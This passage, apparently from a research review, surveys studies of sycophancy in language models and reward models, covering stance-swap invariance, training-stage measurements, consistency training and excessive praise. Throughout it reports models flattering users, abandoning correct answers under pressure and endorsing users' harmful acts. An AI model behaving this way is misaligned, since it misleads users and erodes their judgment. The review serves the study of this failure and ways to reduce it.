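| Shares opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
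| Shares opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the social sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The score generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, although the models already had more than half of their final score after pretraining. The largest late increase was 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, which came after preference training, when the model was learning from tasks with checkable answers.

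Percentages understate some of these changes. When Tülu 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent, its odds of agreeing doubled. With β = 1, a reward bonus of about 0.7 points for agreeing could produce that increase.

The study also has limited bearing on reward models, because all three developers trained the assistant directly on preference pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO) for OLMo and Tülu and a variant of it for SmolLM3. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that much of the supervised data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the assistants through that data too.

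#### Following a suggestion and giving in to an objection

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured almost exactly the quantity in the derivation. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded the log-odds lead of the model's own answer over another option, then inserted a sentence suggesting that option and recorded how much the lead shrank, which they call the push. The push is the stance effect for the case where the stance is removed, so in theory training on an invariant reward would leave it unchanged.

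Every model with only pretraining already moved toward the suggested answer, and these models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the same one had more influence before and after later training. But much of the effect may not be deference, because just mentioning that B was one of the options moved the models at least half as much as a professor endorsing B, and sometimes just as much.

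Later training made models much more confident, multiplying the lead of their preferred answer by between 2 and 20. As a result, the released models changed their answers less often, even though the user's influence on them was no weaker. In three of the families, the influence of the user's own opinion grew considerably. As in the example with 95 and 76 percent, the number of changed answers depends on the model's confidence as well as on the user's influence.

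Objections during a conversation had a different effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version changed theirs more often. When the user instead suggested a specific alternative, the later versions switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. The same suggestion made before the question changed only 12 to 52 percent of answers. Several models changed their most confident answers almost as often as their least confident ones.

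Pretrained models resisted objections here but abandoned most of their correct answers in the study by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, perhaps because the tests were quite different. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and graded free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a single-sentence objection and measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. A model that continues text may well follow a detailed argument but ignore a bare objection.

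#### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Preference training can also add sycophancy that a stance swap would miss. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 on questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

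The DPO data did not obviously favor giving in to the user. Of roughly 260,000 preference pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. A language model judge labeled 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen response 10.6 percent of the time.

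The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a challenge. An assistant trained on those pairs alone had a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, which fell to 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. Across 15 assistants trained on different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the assistants' sycophancy rates.

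If one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, the reward that best fits the labels is

r(x, y) = log( probability that the first model writes y / probability that the second model writes y ).

An assistant trained on this reward becomes more like the first model and less like the second, apparently even in situations the data barely covers. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast with the rejected responses matters.

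Swapping stances in this dataset would achieve little, because the users rarely express a stance that the responses could agree with. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible, but the trained assistant was about as sycophantic as before. They recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are similarly sycophantic. Developers could also add separate examples with swapped stances, but they did not test whether this would counteract the effect. They also did not train an explicit reward model, so it is unclear whether one would learn the same trait from these pairs.

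The jump from 12 to 32 percent is much larger than the 3.3 points that Yang, Zehr and colleagues found for the same stage of the same model, probably because of their longer rebuttals. All three studies found, however, that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to abandon an answer. But when Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with pairs written by the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. So preference training can add a lot of sycophancy or none, depending on the data.

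### Training the assistant to ignore the stance

Developers can also apply the invariance requirement to the assistant itself. This targets the starting policy's existing tendency to agree with the user, which an invariant reward does not correct.

The method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* has two versions. The output version, described earlier, trains the model to give the same response to a prompt with a wrong suggestion as it gave without the suggestion. The activation version trains the model to process the two prompts alike by penalizing the squared distance between its activations on the prompt with the suggestion and the original model's activations on the prompt without it. The penalty applies only to the text at the end that both prompts share.

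The researchers tested the method on MMLU exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested. For comparison, the DPO column gives results for models trained to prefer the response to the neutral prompt over the response to the prompt with the suggestion.

| Model | Before | Output consistency | Activation consistency | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
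| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both forms helped all the Gemma models substantially, and accuracy on the unmodified questions changed by less than 3 points in every case. Gemini gained little, and DPO made it worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on old target responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy on the unmodified questions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 percent.

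The training makes an assistant consistent with its own neutral answer, so that answer has to be good already. The experiments used only wrong suggestions, so like Wei and colleagues' test with absurd sums, they can't rule out that the model learned to reject whatever the user suggests.

#### Rewarding the answer that the evidence supports

Mohsin and colleagues designed their reward to prevent simple stubbornness by using the opposing passages of evidence in their dataset. The main part of the reward compares the model's response under pressure with its response to the same evidence without pressure. The target therefore changes with the evidence, and an assistant that always resisted the user would lose reward whenever the evidence supported the user. Other parts reward following the evidence and penalize both hedging and endorsing the user's claim.

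When users suggested wrong answers, the form of pressure missing from the training data, the sycophancy rate across five models fell from 69–80 percent to 53–64 percent. Every model improved, but all five still gave in more than half the time.

The derivation offers a possible explanation. No part of this reward depends on how hard the user pushes, so in theory it makes the evidence-based answer more likely at every level of pressure without reducing the pressure's influence. The difference between the training prompts and the test questions probably also contributed.

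#### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

These methods need a trustworthy neutral answer or evidence that settles the question. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to do without either by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec introduced in 2004 to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them.

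For each true-or-false question, the assistant produces 64 responses to the same prompt, which includes the user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts how common that answer will be. The reward has two parts. One scores the accuracy of the prediction, and the other is

log( actual share of responses with this answer / predicted share ).

If 70 percent of the responses are "false" but every response predicted 60 percent, answering "false" earns log(0.7/0.6), or about +0.15, while answering "true" earns log(0.3/0.4), or about −0.29. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in very large groups, and under idealized assumptions about the model's beliefs, following the user earns less on average than answering honestly, but they don't prove that training will therefore reduce sycophancy. If all 64 responses follow the user and correctly predict that all of them will, every score is zero,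 so the method can't correct the assistant.

Before training, SmolLM3-3B changed 23 percent of its answers on 100 test questions when the user stated an opinion. Training with the stance-invariant reward lowered this flip rate to 4 percent and raised the model's accuracy with the opinion present from 80 to 93 percent. But the flip rates of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rose by 1 to 3 points. Training SmolLM3 on synthetic data of the kind Wei and colleagues used reduced its flip rate to 1 percent with about one-eightieth of the computation, though that method requires known correct answers.

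Mytsyk and colleagues also warn that an assistant that gives the same answer with and without the user's opinion gets a perfect sycophancy score, whether or not it is honest. Two of their training runs collapsed in this way. In one, they removed the part of the reward that scores predictions, and the assistant gave nearly the same answer to everything. Its flip rate fell by 24 points when the prompt also asked for a prediction, but its accuracy with the user's opinion present fell by 25 points. In the other, a Phi-3 model reached a flip rate of zero on the validation questions, and they had to use the correct answers to choose an earlier version.

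## When should the score depend on what the user says?

Training a reward model to ignore the user's stance assumes that the stance doesn't affect which response is better. But users' messages also contain information that should affect the score. A reward model that ignored everything users said about themselves would pass every swap test, but it would give a peanut recipe the same score whether or not the user had a peanut allergy.

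### What a message can carry

Four kinds of content need different treatment:

- Evidence bears on which answer is correct. It includes arguments, reported observations ("my atlas marks Canberra as the capital") and testimony from someone in a position to know.
- Facts about the user can change which answer is correct. Advice that suits most people may be dangerous for someone with an allergy, and a proof that satisfies a mathematician may be useless to a beginner.
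- Preferences change which response is better for this user, as when someone wants a short answer or a formal letter.
- A bare opinion, such as "I think it is A", gives no reasons and describes no need.

Only the user's bare opinion is plainly irrelevant to whether a factual answer is correct. Canberra is Australia's capital whatever the user believes. But one sentence often contains several kinds of content. "As a nurse, I think this dose is too high" contains an opinion and a credential, and deleting the sentence would remove both.

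### A guess can be evidence

An opinion that has no effect on the answer can still be a clue to it. Suppose the reward model's own evidence gives B a 60 percent chance of being correct and A a 40 percent chance. A user who is right 70 percent of the time on such questions says A. If the two sources are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is correct) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61.

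A scorer that ignores the user still ranks B first, even though B is less likely to be correct. Over many such questions, it would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for always choosing the user's answer.

In log-odds, the same calculation resembles the agreement bonus from earlier sections. The reward model's own evidence puts B ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the user's guess adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to whichever answer the user picks. If scores are log-odds of being correct, the margin in favor of B should be −0.44 when the user says A and +1.25 when the user says B. A good scorer therefore needs a bonus for agreement whose size matches the user's reliability. The 1.5-point bonus in the example about Australia's capital would be right for users who are correct 82 percent of the time.

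One reply is that a guess from this user should change the ranking only when the reward model is quite unsure. If the model's own evidence gave B a 99 percent chance, the user's disagreement would lower that only to 98 percent. Another is that the independence assumption is doubtful, because people and models often share misconceptions. If the user is right only 55 percent of the time on questions where the model gives B a 60 percent chance, B stays ahead despite the user's disagreement.

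Another reply is that users already know their own opinions and usually want an independent view. Suppose the assistant takes the user's guess into account and reports that A is 61 percent likely. A user who treats this as a second opinion and combines it with their own 70 percent confidence will count their guess twice and end up 78 percent sure of A.

An assistant can also learn to use the user's guess even when the reward is invariant. Suppose the reward comes from an answer key, so it depends only on whether the response is correct. The assistant doesn't have the key, and in the example above it gets a higher reward on average by answering A. If users in the training prompts are right 70 percent of the time, an assistant that has to generalize to new questions can learn to lean toward their guesses when it is unsure. Including every prompt with both stances removes that incentive.

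The objection is therefore strongest when there is no answer key, the reward model is unsure and the user is knowledgeable, as is the case in a lot of professional use.

### Do models weigh who is speaking?

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat a user's opinion as evidence. They asked language models for the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that people in a given country would find it acceptable. Each question came in three versions: with no opinion, with a prediction from a named third party, and with the same prediction stated by the user as "I". The difference between a model's answers to the last two versions isolates the extra weight it gives to the user.

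For GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds of the predicted outcome by 0.32, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.08. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the third party's opinion lowered the log-odds by 0.08, but attributing it to the user raised them by 0.62. Comparing only the user's version with the neutral one would give total shifts of 0.40 and 0.55, which would hide most of the difference between these models.

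Atwell and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates to calculate what each probability should have been. This target uses only the evidence in the question, so it stays the same when the user or the third party gives an opinion. The error measure therefore gives the opinion no weight, which fits poorly with the paper's premise.

They then trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 toward these targets in two ways. A version of DPO reduced the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.41. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 0.12 but raised the shift for a third party from about zero to 0.66, so the model deferred less to the user but more to other people. A reward model trained only on swaps of "I think" might similarly learn to favor whatever the user's friend thinks.

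*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests models on problems where Bayes' rule gives the exact amount they should update. Each episode has a hidden fact with two equally likely values, and the model sees signals whose reliability is stated. A user then disagrees with the model. This disagreement is evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable, but only pressure if it describes the user as no better than chance.

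Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer nearly as often when the user was no better than chance (54 percent of the time) as when an expert disagreed (60 percent). The 3-billion-parameter version changed its answer 92 percent of the time in both cases.

Newer and larger models seem to do better. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic exam questions with a claim in favor of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source increased. When the user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. They behaved about the same whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. These results suggest that much of the models' agreement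 came from treating claims as information. Still, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

### Resisting pressure can mean ignoring evidence

If agreement with users is partly a misjudgment of evidence, training against it may make models worse at using evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found this pattern across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had initially gotten wrong, so much of Opus 5's resistance was a mistake. Instructions that discouraged deference to the user also made models less responsive to credible sources.

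In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach four small open models to keep a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. They then measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. Three of the models became more resistant to objections on all four datasets, but in nine of those twelve combinations of model and dataset, they also became worse at using evidence. In the most extreme case, the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave in to objections fell by 33 percentage points, and the rate at which it corrected mistakes fell by about 50.

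The trade-off did not appear on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, where the same Llama model improved on both measures. Training on both behaviors at once also helped, but both improved in only 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Yang and Yeung found a more extreme case when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only to resist pressure. The model then kept its answer under pressure every time, even when the wording was unfamiliar. But it updated on real evidence only 1 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent before fine-tuning. These experiments all involve assistants, but a reward model could plausibly fail in the same way. If nothing the user says ever changes the label in its training data, training doesn't teach it to take what the user says into account.

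#### Methods that try to keep both

Mohsin and colleagues define the two goals separately. Write π for the assistant, P for the user's pressure, C for the evidence in the prompt, C′ for opposing evidence and Q for the question. Pressure independence requires

π( · | P, C, Q ) = π( · | no pressure, C, Q ),

and evidence responsiveness requires

π( · | P, C, Q ) ≠ π( · | P, C′, Q ).

An assistant that never changes its answer satisfies the equality but violates the inequality. Removing one term at a time from the reward described earlier had fairly specific effects. Without the pressure term, the shift in Llama 3.1's answers between weak and strong pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its response to opposing evidence barely changed. Without the term that rewards adopting the position supported by opposing evidence, the difference between its answers to the two sets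 of evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24.

On factual questions, training improved both Llama 3's resistance to the user's stance and its responsiveness to evidence. This is the best sign that training can increase resistance without making a model ignore evidence. But the same kind of automatic classifier supplied both the reward and these scores, so the results may partly reflect that classifier's biases.

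Yang and Yeung's own method needs no training. They run the model on a second version of the prompt, with the pressure removed and the evidence kept, and copy some of the resulting activations into the original run. This gave perfect scores for both resisting pressure and updating correctly. The scores are less surprising given that someone must first write the neutral version and could then just use the model's answer to it. Yang and Yeung present the result as an upper bound. A trained version that works without the second prompt resisted pressure 73 percent of the time and updated correctly 97 percent of the time.

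Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used prompting instead. They attached sentences such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case" to yes-or-no debate questions and scored sycophancy as

S = log₁₀[ P(yes | nudge toward yes) / P(yes | nudge toward no) ],

with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means that "yes" is ten times as likely after a nudge toward it. A direct instruction not to be sycophantic had uneven effects and made one Llama model worse. Ten worked examples, each of which considered what the answer would be under the opposite assumption, did much better. With strongly worded nudges, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02.

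To check that the worked examples did not make models ignore evidence, Bhalla and Gligorić added factual evidence to 100 of the questions and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a nudge toward "yes", it answered "yes" 42 to 43 percent of the time without evidence, 57 to 59 percent with supporting evidence and 28 to 32 percent with opposing evidence. The evidence still affected the answers, but every prompt included the worked examples, so the test doesn't show whether they weakened that effect. The test also covers only one model, and Claude Sonnet wrote the evidence.

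### Blocking one path from the stance to the score

A compromise is to stop the user's stance from raising the score of responses that endorse it, while allowing the stance to affect the score in other ways. The idea comes from research on fair decisions, including Silvia Chiappa's 2019 work on path-specific counterfactual fairness, which Yang and Yeung cite. In a standard example, an applicant's gender may affect a university's decision directly or through their choice of department, because some departments reject more people. Someone might consider the direct effect unfair but accept the effect through the department. A path-specific rule then requires the decision to stay the same when gender is changed along the direct path only.

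For a reward model, let e be the evidence in the message, u the user's needs and preferences, and s the bare opinion. The requirement becomes

r(q, e, u, s, y₁) − r(q, e, u, s, y₂) = r(q, e, u, s′, y₁) − r(q, e, u, s′, y₂).

This is the margin invariance from earlier, with e and u held fixed. The margin can still change when the evidence changes or when the user mentions an allergy.

Tone should be an exception to the rule of ignoring the user's stance, because a mistaken user should get a differently worded answer from one who is right. If the user guesses that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra" addresses the mistake, and the reward model can reasonably give it extra credit for that. The extra credit becomes a problem if agreement always earns more of it. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point higher on accuracy. If a well-worded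 correction and "Yes, it is Sydney" each earn 0.5 points for tone, the correction still leads by 1 point. If the correction earns only 0.1 for tone, its lead shrinks to 0.6, and the tone score has reintroduced the bias toward agreement.

One way to enforce this would be to score the best-worded version of each answer and require the difference between their scores to stay the same when the user's opinion is swapped. No published reward model appears to do this. It would also be hard to apply when a response softens its conclusion, because a vague answer can be mistaken for a tactful one.

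### When users want different things

Copying a label across a swap assumes that the same response would be better for the new user. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why ordinary preference data makes this hard to check. The person who writes a prompt often judges the responses too, so their traits can influence both the question and the choice. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model may learn that niche medical questions call for jargon, even though a patient who asked the same question would want a different kind of answer.

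They tested this kind of confounding with HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on a different type of prompt. They added synthetic labels for the missing combinations so they could vary how closely the rater's goal matched the type of prompt. Every reward model received the applicable goal as an input. The table shows the accuracy of their best design, which used separate outputs for the two goals and an adversary to discourage the model from encoding the rater's goal in its internal representation.

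| Prompts that match the rater's goal in training | Accuracy on matching prompts | Accuracy on mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

When each rater goal was always paired with the same type of prompt in training, the model did little better than chance on mismatched prompts. The training data had no examples of a helpfulness rater judging a prompt meant to elicit harm, so the model could not separate the effect of the rater's goal from that of the prompt. Stance data could have the same gap if, for example, only people who believe in a remedy ask about it and rate the answers.

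#### The conflict with personalization

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for differences between users by giving the reward model information about the user and letting the score depend on it. Personalized reward models are designed to do this. But if that information includes the user's beliefs, ordinary training will teach the reward model to favor responses that match them, because a match helps predict which response the user will choose. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot distinguish a preference for short answers from a preference for being told one is right.

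Personalized assistants can have the same problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a memory profile of the user was associated with more agreement, although not in every model. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, tests whether they accept a user's factual errors, confirm memories that are not in their records, or always take the user's side in moral disputes.

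A partial solution is to give the reward model the user's needs and preferences but withhold their opinion on the question. This won't remove every hint, since a profile that mentions party membership reveals a lot about political opinions. Developers could also let some traits affect only how the assistant delivers its answer. A user who seems closed to disagreement might get a gentler correction, but its content should be the same.

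Some users sincerely want agreement, such as a runner who asks for encouragement the night before a marathon. Whether to honor that preference depends on the stakes, and invariance can't determine the answer.

### Which parts of a prompt to swap

The table lists rules for building training data based on these distinctions. Most of the evidence is about assistants, so the rules are largely untested for reward models.

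| Part of the prompt | What to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bare opinion or guess | Swap or delete it, and copy the label if the answer is known | Similar training has reduced sycophancy in assistants; no published test on a reward model with copied labels |
| Insistence or demands for agreement | Vary the strength and keep the evidence fixed | Mohsin and colleagues had some success with assistants |
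| Arguments and observations | Keep them when swapping the opinion; add pairs in which the evidence and the label both change | Mixed results in assistants from Ma and colleagues; better results from Mohsin and colleagues |
| Relevant expertise or track record | Keep it fixed when swapping the opinion | Yang and Yeung tested how assistants use stated reliability, but not this rule |
| Needs, such as an allergy or a beginner's level | Get a new label whenever they change | No direct test in the studies above |
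| Preferences and goals | Get a new label, or tell the reward model which goal applies | Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested two goals with synthetic labels |

The condition in the first row matters because copying a label when nobody knows the answer ignores any evidence in the user's guess. In the example with a 60 percent reward model and a 70 percent user, a label copied from the neutral version would favor the less likely answer whenever the user said A. It is probably safer to leave such questions out of the swapped data.

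The pairs with changed evidence should include evidence in the user's own words. Ma and colleagues found that models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer mistakes when a note began with "I think" than when the prompt presented it as a reference note. Training a reward model to discount everything after "I think" could make this worse. Developers can check for this by measuring how much the margin changes when only the user's opinion changes and, separately, when the user gives a good reason for the other answer.

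## Which forms of sycophancy can a stance swap not represent?

A developer can swap a stance only if the user has expressed one, and a lot of sycophancy occurs when the user hasn't. Someone who asks how to make new friends states no opinion, but an assistant can still flatter them or hold back useful criticism.

A stance swap can represent a form of sycophancy only under three conditions:

1. The prompt contains an identifiable stance. Someone can point to the words that convey what the user believes or wants to hear.
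2. The stance has a coherent opposite. A developer can reverse those words and leave the question, the facts and both responses as they were.
3. The fault appears as a difference between the two versions. The reward model favors the worse response more under one stance than under the other.

A guess such as "I think it is A" meets all three conditions. The words are easy to find, "I think it is B" is a natural opposite, and swapping the guess changes the margin of a reward model with an agreement bias. A stated opinion such as "I love this poem" also meets them, because another user could dislike the same poem and the better feedback would still be the same. Most other forms of sycophancy fail at least one condition.

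### Praise that every user gets

A bonus for flattering every user stays the same when the user's stance is swapped. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for answering B, the correct capital of Australia, and 1 point for opening with "Great question!", whatever the user guesses.

| Response | Score if the user guesses A | Score if the user guesses B |
|---|---|---|
| "It is A" | 0 | 0 |
| "Great question! It is A" | 1 | 1 |
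| "It is B" | 1 | 1 |
| "Great question! It is B" | 2 | 2 |

The two columns are identical, so a paired-margin penalty would be zero, but the policy still learns to praise. If the starting policy opens with the phrase 10 percent of the time, training raises that to 23 percent with β = 1 and to 86 percent with β = 4.

Swapped training data wouldn't help either. If raters chose the response that opens with praise, the swapped copy keeps that label, so the dataset has two examples favoring praise instead of one.

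To expose this fault, a test has to change what the user did to earn the praise. *Sycophantic Praise* defines excess praise as

max( 0, praise given − praise warranted ),

where the warranted amount rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the user's expected ability. Warm congratulations suit a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but the same words sound patronizing to an engineer. By this measure, 12 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, as did 15 percent from GPT-5.4 and 32 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

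Claude Sonnet praised excessively in 42 percent of responses to users' moral reasoning but in only 0.3 percent of responses about chemistry. Stance swaps are easiest to build from factual questions, so a swapped dataset would probably contain few examples of excessive praise.

The definition suggests a different kind of training pair. A developer could replace a user's strong argument with a shallow one, keep the same two responses, and require the reward model to reduce the flattering response's margin over the plain one. A model that gave praise a constant bonus would fail this test. But someone would have to decide how much praise each argument deserves, and people disagree about this. Two experienced teachers who labeled responses for excessive praise reached only moderate agreement with each other, and slightly less with the researchers.

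### Does removing agreement remove praise?

A swap might still reduce praise indirectly if agreement and praise come from the same mechanism inside a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tested whether they do in assistants, using arithmetic problems and simple facts. It independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response praised the user, then found a direction in the model's activations for each behavior by subtracting averages, as Fein and colleagues did.

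Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreement with a wrong user and agreement with a right user had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Adding one of these directions to the model's activations mostly changed the matching behavior. Steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement changed how often it agreed with wrong users by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviors averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

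In conversations of several turns where the user relies on a false assumption, steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement made it stop challenging the assumption about a quarter of a turn earlier and didn't affect praise.

These results make it unlikely that training a reward model only to ignore the user's stance would also stop an assistant from flattering people. They don't rule it out, because training can change two behaviors together even when researchers can change each one separately. The experiments also didn't include reward models, where Fein and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement hard to tell apart. The findings may differ partly because Fein and colleagues used activations from just before the final score, whereas the two directions in Qwen3-30B were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved somewhat closer again near the end.

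### When the user has stated no view

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for what it calls social sycophancy. The benchmark draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by affirming them or avoiding anything that might challenge them, even when the user hasn't stated a belief.

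They gave 11 models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and had GPT-4o label both the models' responses and human replies to the same requests.

| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Gives hedged or vague suggestions instead of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

In one example, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. A human reply suggests a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek's begins by telling her that her feelings are completely normal. Her question contains no stance to swap. DeepSeek also may not have done anything wrong, since a little reassurance may be welcome, and Cheng, Yu and colleagues don't treat the human rate as ideal.

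Preference data slightly favor this behavior. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, 47 percent of preferred responses were indirect, compared with 41 percent of rejected ones. In 1,445 pairs of responses to advice requests from other datasets, 38 percent of preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33 percent of rejected ones. A reward model could learn these preferences as fixed bonuses, which would pass a swap test for the same reason that the bonus for "Great question!" does.

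*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *ELEPHANT*, states that a model can give truthful answers that ignore users' stated beliefs and still be sycophantic when users state none. The model comparisons in *ELEPHANT* support this. In earlier research, Llama 3 8B was about twice as sycophantic as the 70B Llama on factual questions, but the two have similar scores for social sycophancy.

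#### What unwarranted affirmation does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often models endorse something the user has done or plans to do. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average. They also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

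The endorsement rate counts only responses that clearly endorse or reject the action. For general advice, the median model gave 885 such responses to 3,027 questions. Because the rate excludes responses that avoid a verdict, it is a poor measure of how often assistants withhold criticism.

The paper also gives an example of validation that contradicts the user. A user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you." A simple agreement detector would count this reply as disagreement. If a developer changed the message to "I think I did nothing wrong", the same reply would still validate the user, and a reward model that favored it equally in both cases would pass the swap test.

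Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a response that either affirmed their actions or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. The affirming responses made participants 25 to 62 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live conversations.

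Participants still rated the affirming responses as higher in quality and trusted the models more. This is a problem for reward models trained on similar judgments, because copying such labels across a stance swap would preserve the preference for affirmation. Warm and neutral styles had statistically indistinguishable effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

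#### Requests for reassurance

Some emotional validation does depend on words that a developer can change. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) took items from *ELEPHANT* and wrote eight versions of each. One was neutral, and others added confidence, uncertainty, distress, the support of other people, or a request for reassurance. They tested nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In a check on a subset of the items, asking for reassurance raised the sycophancy rate by 22 points on statements containing unsupported assumptions and by 15 points on Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster. Expressing distress had much less effect, lowering the rate by 1 point on the statements and raising it by 5 on the posts. A request for reassurance meets all three conditions, because a developer can replace it with a request for honest criticism and keep the same response marked as chosen,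 since the assistant's judgment shouldn't change even if its tone reasonably may.

Huang and colleagues also calculated a sensitivity score, the share of the 28 possible pairs of versions that received different labels. If one version of an item gets a different label from the other seven, the item scores 7/28, or 0.25. A model that is sycophantic in all eight versions scores 0, the same as a model that is never sycophantic.

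On open-ended advice, Llama 3.1 8B was sycophantic in 67 percent of its responses to neutral prompts, but its average sensitivity to the added sentences was only 0.12. Perfect invariance to those sentences would therefore leave most of its sycophancy in place. Huang and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity together with the rate of sycophancy on neutral prompts.

### Premises with no simple opposite

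Loaded questions convey a stance, but reversing it can change what the user is asking. "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" assumes that the coworker is the problem. Few people would ask how to approach an easygoing coworker, and those who did would need different advice. Deleting "difficult" leaves a sensible neutral question but removes the user's reason for asking it.

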